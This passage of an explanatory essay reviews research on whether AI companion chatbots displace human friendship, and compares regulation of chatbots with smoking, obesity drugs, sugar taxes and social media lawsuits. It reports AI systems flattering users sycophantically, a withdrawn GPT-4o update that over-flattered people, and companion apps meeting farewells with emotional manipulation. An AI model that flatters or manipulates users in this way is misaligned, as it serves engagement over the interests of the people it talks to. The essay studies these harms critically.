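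*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a control group that used no chatbot. The study asked 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is much larger than the effects found in most trials of giving up social media.

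The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. The chatbot may have made them more interested in other people or left them unsatisfied. Those who saw it as more human believed it had helped their relationships more, but their scores on a separate scale of social health did not support this.

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly an AI behaved like a friend. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted set amounts of it to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the study talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

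People liked moderately warm versions best. The appeal of warmth therefore peaks and then falls, as the pigeons' responses to light did when researchers tested a wide enough range. Nobody has measured how warm a human friend would be on this scale, so the peak could be within the human range or beyond it. Typical models released in 2025 were slightly less warm than the most popular version.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Meanwhile, people said they would be sadder to lose the AI, especially in the last week, and those who had used warmer versions were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting the AI more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23 per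 cent of participants, but 25 per cent would show it if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random. In the more informative comparison, between randomly assigned groups, about one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, and the trial was large enough to conclude that an effect of more than about 0.1 standard deviations is unlikely. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. This seems to be because the political group improved, since the personal group did about as well as people who had talked to the AI only once.

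Ibrahim and colleagues' longest experiment lasted three weeks and included 1,364 Americans. People who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their human contacts than people who used a neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people. They still felt slightly more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, but the gap was only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral AI. The sycophantic AI may therefore have changed the standard they judged their friends by without replacing them. The dilemmas involved questionable behaviour, which probably gave flattery more influence than it would have in ordinary conversation.

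### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. The two-week group's loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day group's, and they had more in-person contact with others. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their general well-being did not improve significantly.

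Few of these people were using AI for company. About 84 per cent said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues when they could not ask an AI. A tool can therefore displace human contact by being convenient, without exaggerating any social cue.

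The result has some weaknesses. About 26 per cent of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. Everyone also knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to give up AI may expect to become more sociable and try to be. Only about 42 per cent of answers on social life described an improvement, and about the same share described little or no change.

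These findings do not contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, who found no change in time spent with others. Their study compared two kinds of AI, both of which could have displaced human contact equally.

### Heavy users and lonely users

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier loneliness. They also socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, so a bad month may have led some of them to talk more. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

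Heavy users of AI companions can be much lonelier than other people simply because lonely people are more likely to become heavy users. Suppose that 20 per cent of people are lonely, and that 30 per cent of lonely people but only 10 per cent of the rest become heavy users. About 43 per cent of heavy users will then be lonely, even if the companion has no effect on anyone. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish this selection effect from harm. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that heavier users had smaller social networks, and acknowledged that heavy use could be either the cause or the result. The same problem affects the survey by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025). People in it who had few friends and sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users,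 Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less connected to others went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who increased such use went on to feel more isolated. The second result came from a single question about emotional isolation and did not appear on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise caution.

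Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter of these 439 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their use as companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

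The estimated effect along this path is small. Each standard deviation of extra intensity went with 0.17 less time in person, and each standard deviation of time in person went with about 0.14 more well-being, so their product is about 0.02. Because Zhang and colleagues measured time in person only at the second survey, they cannot tell whether the chatbots reduced it or whether people who had become isolated for other reasons turned to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and the statistical corrections for this depend on assumptions about why they left.

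### What would decide between the two accounts

Users should feel less lonely whether an AI companion provides the benefits of belonging or only satisfies the desire for it, so a fall in loneliness cannot show which is happening. Researchers therefore have to measure the benefits of company directly. The most useful trial would recruit people who have few friends, randomly offer them an AI companion, regular contact with a human volunteer or neither, and follow them for at least a year. Another trial could ask people who already use AI companions for friendship to stop using them, as Zhao and colleagues did with users of a general assistant.

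| Measurement | If companions displace people | If companions supplement people |
|---|---|---|
| Time with others after users give up a companion | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Number of people a user could ask for help, after a year with a companion | Lower than without one | The same or higher |
| Time that users' friends and partners spend in company | Falls | Stays about the same |

To study heavy use without selection bias, researchers could randomly assign daily limits to people who already talk to companions for hours. They should also report results separately for people who had close friends at the start and people who had none. If companions harm some users by taking time from a marriage and help others by filling time spent alone, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

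None of these trials would show whether an AI companion is a supernormal stimulus. Testing that would require giving users a choice between a companion and an equally available friend. If most users chose the friend, any displacement would occur mainly because friends are harder to reach.

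## Whether people and institutions adapt in time

People who think the comparison with animals is misleading expect humans to learn from experience, warn each other and change the rules. Those alarmed by AI reply that its products change too fast for this. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT 21 months later, in February 2026. Researchers will often need more time than that to recruit users of an AI companion, follow them for a year and publish the results. Earlier products suggest how long each kind of adaptation takes.

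### Smoking

American adults smoked an average of about 50 cigarettes each in 1900, nearly 2,000 in 1940 and more than 4,300 in 1963. In 1950, large studies in Britain and the United States found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. In 1964, the US Surgeon General accepted that smoking caused lung cancer in men. A year later, 42 per cent of American adults smoked. The share did not halve until about 2005, and by 2023 it was about 11 per cent.

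People had been smoking in large numbers for decades before researchers had good evidence of the harm, and smoking took another 55 years to fall by half. Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that tobacco control had prevented 8 million early deaths in the United States since 1964, and that smoking had caused 17.7 million in the same period.

Individual learning was not the only cause of the decline, because governments also taxed cigarettes, restricted advertising and banned smoking indoors. People also did not benefit equally. In 2021 about 3 per cent of Americans with a graduate degree smoked, compared with about 31 per cent of those whose highest qualification was a high school equivalency certificate.

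Part of the delay was biological, since lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking. Tobacco companies lengthened the delay by disputing the evidence. When a product's fault is obvious at once, people can react much faster, as they did when OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users after three days of complaints. An AI companion that slowly weakened someone's friendships would be more like a cigarette, because the user might not notice for years and might then blame something else.

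### Drugs that weaken the response

Semaglutide, sold for weight loss as Wegovy, reduces the desire to eat rather than changing the food. It imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal, and acts on parts of the brain that control appetite. John Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave it to 30 people with obesity for 12 weeks. When participants could eat as much as they liked, they ate 24 per cent less than on a placebo, and they reported fewer cravings. If modern food supplies too much energy before people feel full, as the feeding trials suggest, a drug that makes them feel full sooner acts fairly directly on a cause of overeating.

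In a trial of 1,961 adults published in 2021, John Wilding and colleagues found that people lost 14.9 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks on semaglutide and 2.4 per cent on a placebo. A year after stopping, participants had regained about two-thirds of the weight, so the drug suppresses the response to food but does not lastingly change it. A larger trial in people with heart disease found that 6.5 per cent of those on semaglutide had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 8.0 per cent on a placebo.

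American obesity figures have stopped rising, but weight-loss injections probably explain only part of this. A government survey that measured a sample of adults between August 2021 and August 2023 found that 40.3 per cent had obesity, compared with 42.4 per cent in 2017–2018. That difference could be due to chance, and few people were taking the injections for weight loss when the survey began. Gallup polls, which rely on self-reported height and weight, found a fall from 39.9 per cent in 2022 to 37.0 per cent in 2025. The share of adults taking the injections for weight loss rose from 5.8 to 12.4 per cent over roughly the second half of that period.

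Someone with a body mass index of 35 who loses 15 per cent of their weight drops just below 30, the threshold for obesity. For the drugs to explain the whole decline Gallup found, about a quarter of the people taking them would have had to fall below 30. This is plausible, but Gallup surveyed different people each year, so it could not check whether that many did. The obesity rate also does not reflect some of the benefit, because a person whose index falls from 45 to 38 still counts as obese.

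An effective and widely used drug for obesity arrived about 40 years after obesity began to rise quickly in the United States in the late 1970s. A similar remedy for AI companions would be harder to design. A small 2025 trial found that the obesity drug semaglutide reduced craving for alcohol, which suggests that one drug can weaken several desires. But a drug that weakened people's desire for a chatbot's company might also make them less interested in seeing friends.

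### Taxes on sugary drinks

Mexico introduced a tax of one peso per litre on sugary drinks in 2014, which raised prices by about 10 per cent. Arantxa Colchero and colleagues estimated that purchases were 5.5 per cent lower than expected in the first year and 9.7 per cent lower in the second. Philadelphia's tax, which began in 2017, was much higher. Christina Roberto and colleagues found that sales of taxed drinks at large shops in the city fell by 51 per cent, or by 38 per cent after allowing for customers who shopped outside the city instead.

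Britain designed its levy to make manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks. They pay nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and the government gave them two years' notice. Peter Scarborough and colleagues found that the share of drinks above that level fell from about half to 15 per cent between 2015 and early 2019. Companies often replaced the sugar with sweeteners, so the levy worked partly by encouraging them to separate sweetness from calories.

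The effect on health is less certain. Nina Rogers and colleagues (2023) estimated that obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 8 per cent lower than it would have been without the levy, but they found no similar reduction in boys or younger children. They compared obesity with its earlier trend and had no comparison group without the levy, so something else may explain the reduction in girls.

Taxes on sugary drinks worked within a few years of being introduced, but governments introduced them only after the drinks had been popular for generations. Governments could also measure how much sugar a drink contained, whereas nobody has an equally simple measure of how much a chatbot exploits its users.

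### Rules for companion chatbots

California passed its first law on companion chatbots in October 2025, about three years after Character.AI opened to the public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

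An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the schedule that makes slot machines hard to stop playing, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law does not require this. Ordinary users will rarely see its three-hour reminder, since the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 28 minutes a day.

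In September 2026 California replaced its companion chatbot rules for minors with a stricter law. According to The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the default settings, which only a parent can change, limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, turn off notifications and restrict the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Most of these duties begin in July 2027, and operators have until at least January 2029 to complete the first independent audits.

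The limits on time and flattery do not protect adults unless an operator chooses to apply the children's settings to everyone. Chinese regulators' draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025, covered users of all ages. They would have required providers to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and barred them from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the date approached, so the rules changed products almost at once. The rules' effect on users' loneliness and dependence is not yet known.

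### Platforms in court

Governments have had longer to respond to social media. In September 2026 California also passed a law on addictive features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that platforms must stop offering these features to users under 16 or keep those users off entirely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the law's definition was so broad that it would amount to a ban and cut young people off from useful information.

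Courts have begun to consider similar claims. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first such case to reach trial and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, ABC News reported. They deny designing their platforms to addict young people. A second trial ended in November during jury selection, when Snap, the last remaining defendant, reached the settlements described in Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

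Meta reached a much larger settlement with most American states in August. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put it at $17.1 billion, and other reports put it at up to $18 billion. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, reports that Meta will pay over ten years and will withhold $5.3 billion unless TikTok and YouTube make similar agreements. Even the full amount, $1.8 billion a year, is less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the promised changes to Instagram and Facebook may matter more than the money.

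Not every claim has succeeded. *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts. The outcomes so far are also weak evidence of how many people the platforms harm, because a jury decides whether a company probably harmed one person, and a company may settle to avoid an expensive or embarrassing trial.

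### Why a platform can keep users who want it gone

If users can leave a harmful product, markets should correct it without help from courts. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a reason users may stay. The researchers asked American college students how much they would want to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else continued. They also asked what the students would pay, or want to be paid, for all participating students at their university, including themselves, to give it up together. The students knew the researchers might carry out some of the offers, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

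The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that the average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit the platform if others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $6. About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users placed a negative value on having the platform on their campus.

If a world without the platform counts as zero, these answers show how well off the average user is in each situation. The average TikTok user would pay $24 for a world without it, so they are at −$24 while everyone uses it. Leaving alone would be $55 worse, which puts them at −$79.

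| Situation for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses the platform | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone uses it, including this student | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone else uses it and this student does not | −$79 | −$53 |

Each student is better off staying on a platform as long as the others stay, even though all of them would be better off if everyone left. Even students who understood this perfectly and had complete self-control could not escape the problem by acting alone. Among users who wished their platform did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok.

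A few departures would not be enough to get the rest to leave. When students imagined that the others would also receive an offer to leave, and that some would accept, the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to leave. The company could gain by making life worse for people who stay away. If it hid more posts from people without accounts, the value of leaving alone might fall from −$79 to −$89. Users would then want $65 to leave instead of $55, although the platform had not improved for anyone. A researcher who looked only at the amount users wanted would conclude that the platform had become more valuable.

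Only 5 per cent of the students said they would prefer a world without map apps, so a general dislike of phones cannot explain the result.

The exact amounts are less reliable. According to a 2023 draft of the paper, only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part in a possible deactivation, and the main results came from 291 TikTok users and 230 Instagram users. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of the main sample. Some people may also have wanted a month's break more than a permanent end. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 60 per cent valued a campus-wide break.

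Collective rules can release people from such a trap because they apply to everyone at once. When a school bans phones, pupils no longer fear missing what classmates are posting during the day. By early 2026, 34 American states restricted phones in schools, though mostly for other reasons. Bursztyn and colleagues think regulating particular features, or perhaps imposing moderate taxes, makes more sense than banning social media for adults, because many users value it.

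AI companions should be easier to leave than social media, since people talk to them in private and wouldn't miss out on what other users are doing if they quit. People could still be trapped if so many others preferred AI companions that anyone who wanted human friends could no longer find any. No experiment has yet measured whether this is happening.

### How the speeds compare

| Product | Became common or available | Response | Time between |
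|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes in the US | Common by 1940 | Adult smoking rate halved by about 2005 | 65 years |
| Diets that raised US obesity | Late 1970s | Semaglutide approved for weight loss in 2021 | About 40 years |
| Instagram | 2010 | First jury verdict on addictive design in 2026 | 15 years |
| Companion chatbots | Character.AI opened in 2022 | First Californian rules in force in 2026 | About 3 years |

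The delays have become shorter, but the responses are not equivalent, because the smoking figure counts people who no longer smoke and the chatbot figure measures only the time until a law took effect. California replaced its first chatbot rules for minors 11 months after passing them and ten months before operators have to file their first annual reports. Legislators are now acting quickly, but with little evidence of whether their previous rules worked.

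AI products change even faster. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model after 15 months, and a company can change a chatbot's personality overnight. Human institutions adapt far faster than cuckoo hosts, whose defences take generations to spread, but they can still finish studying a product after it is gone.

A new AI model may carry the same dangers as the last, because companies can use flattery, clingy farewells and constant availability in any model. Evidence about one version may therefore apply to the next. California's ban on excessive flattery of children applies whichever model a company uses. Such rules can keep up as long as the methods that attract people change more slowly than the software, but they would fall behind if AI kept producing methods that regulators hadn't anticipated.

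Researchers could find out which is happening by repeating the same tests on successive products. Regulation would be working if companion apps answered fewer farewells with emotional manipulation after the new rules took effect, and companies did not switch to other tricks. For individuals, researchers could track the gap that Allcott and colleagues estimated between how much people use their phones and how much they would without self-control problems. If the gap shrank as people gained experience with a product, they would be learning to handle it. Adaptation would be too slow if each new generation of products widened the gap before people had learned to handle the last.

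### Tools that help people resist

AI could also help people adapt faster. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that used a language model to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Those who saw fewer hostile political posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but the extension worked without X's cooperation. A similar tool could move posts a user would regret reading to the bottom of their feed, or warn them that a chatbot has agreed with everything they said.

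Simpler tools can work too. David Grüning and colleagues (2023) studied an app that makes people wait a few seconds before opening another app they want to use less. Users abandoned 36 per cent of their attempts to open those apps, and after six weeks they were trying to open them 37 per cent less often. The study had no control group, and users had chosen to install the app, so it would probably do less for other people.

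These tools have to compete with products that are more pleasant to use in the moment. Many people prefer a sycophantic AI, so a chatbot that told them to stop might not keep them for long. People are more willing to accept restraint in advance, as Allcott and colleagues' experiment with phone limits showed. A company that sells such a tool needs to earn money from something other than the time people spend with it, or it will have the same incentive as the makers of the products the tool is supposed to control.

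A personal filter cannot free someone from a collective trap, because their friends are still on the platform. Software could instead collect pledges to leave the platform that take effect only once enough people have signed. Some of Bursztyn's team have founded a company, Nomo, that organises shared breaks from social media, so they have a financial interest in the idea. They say it is an open question whether many people will adopt such services.
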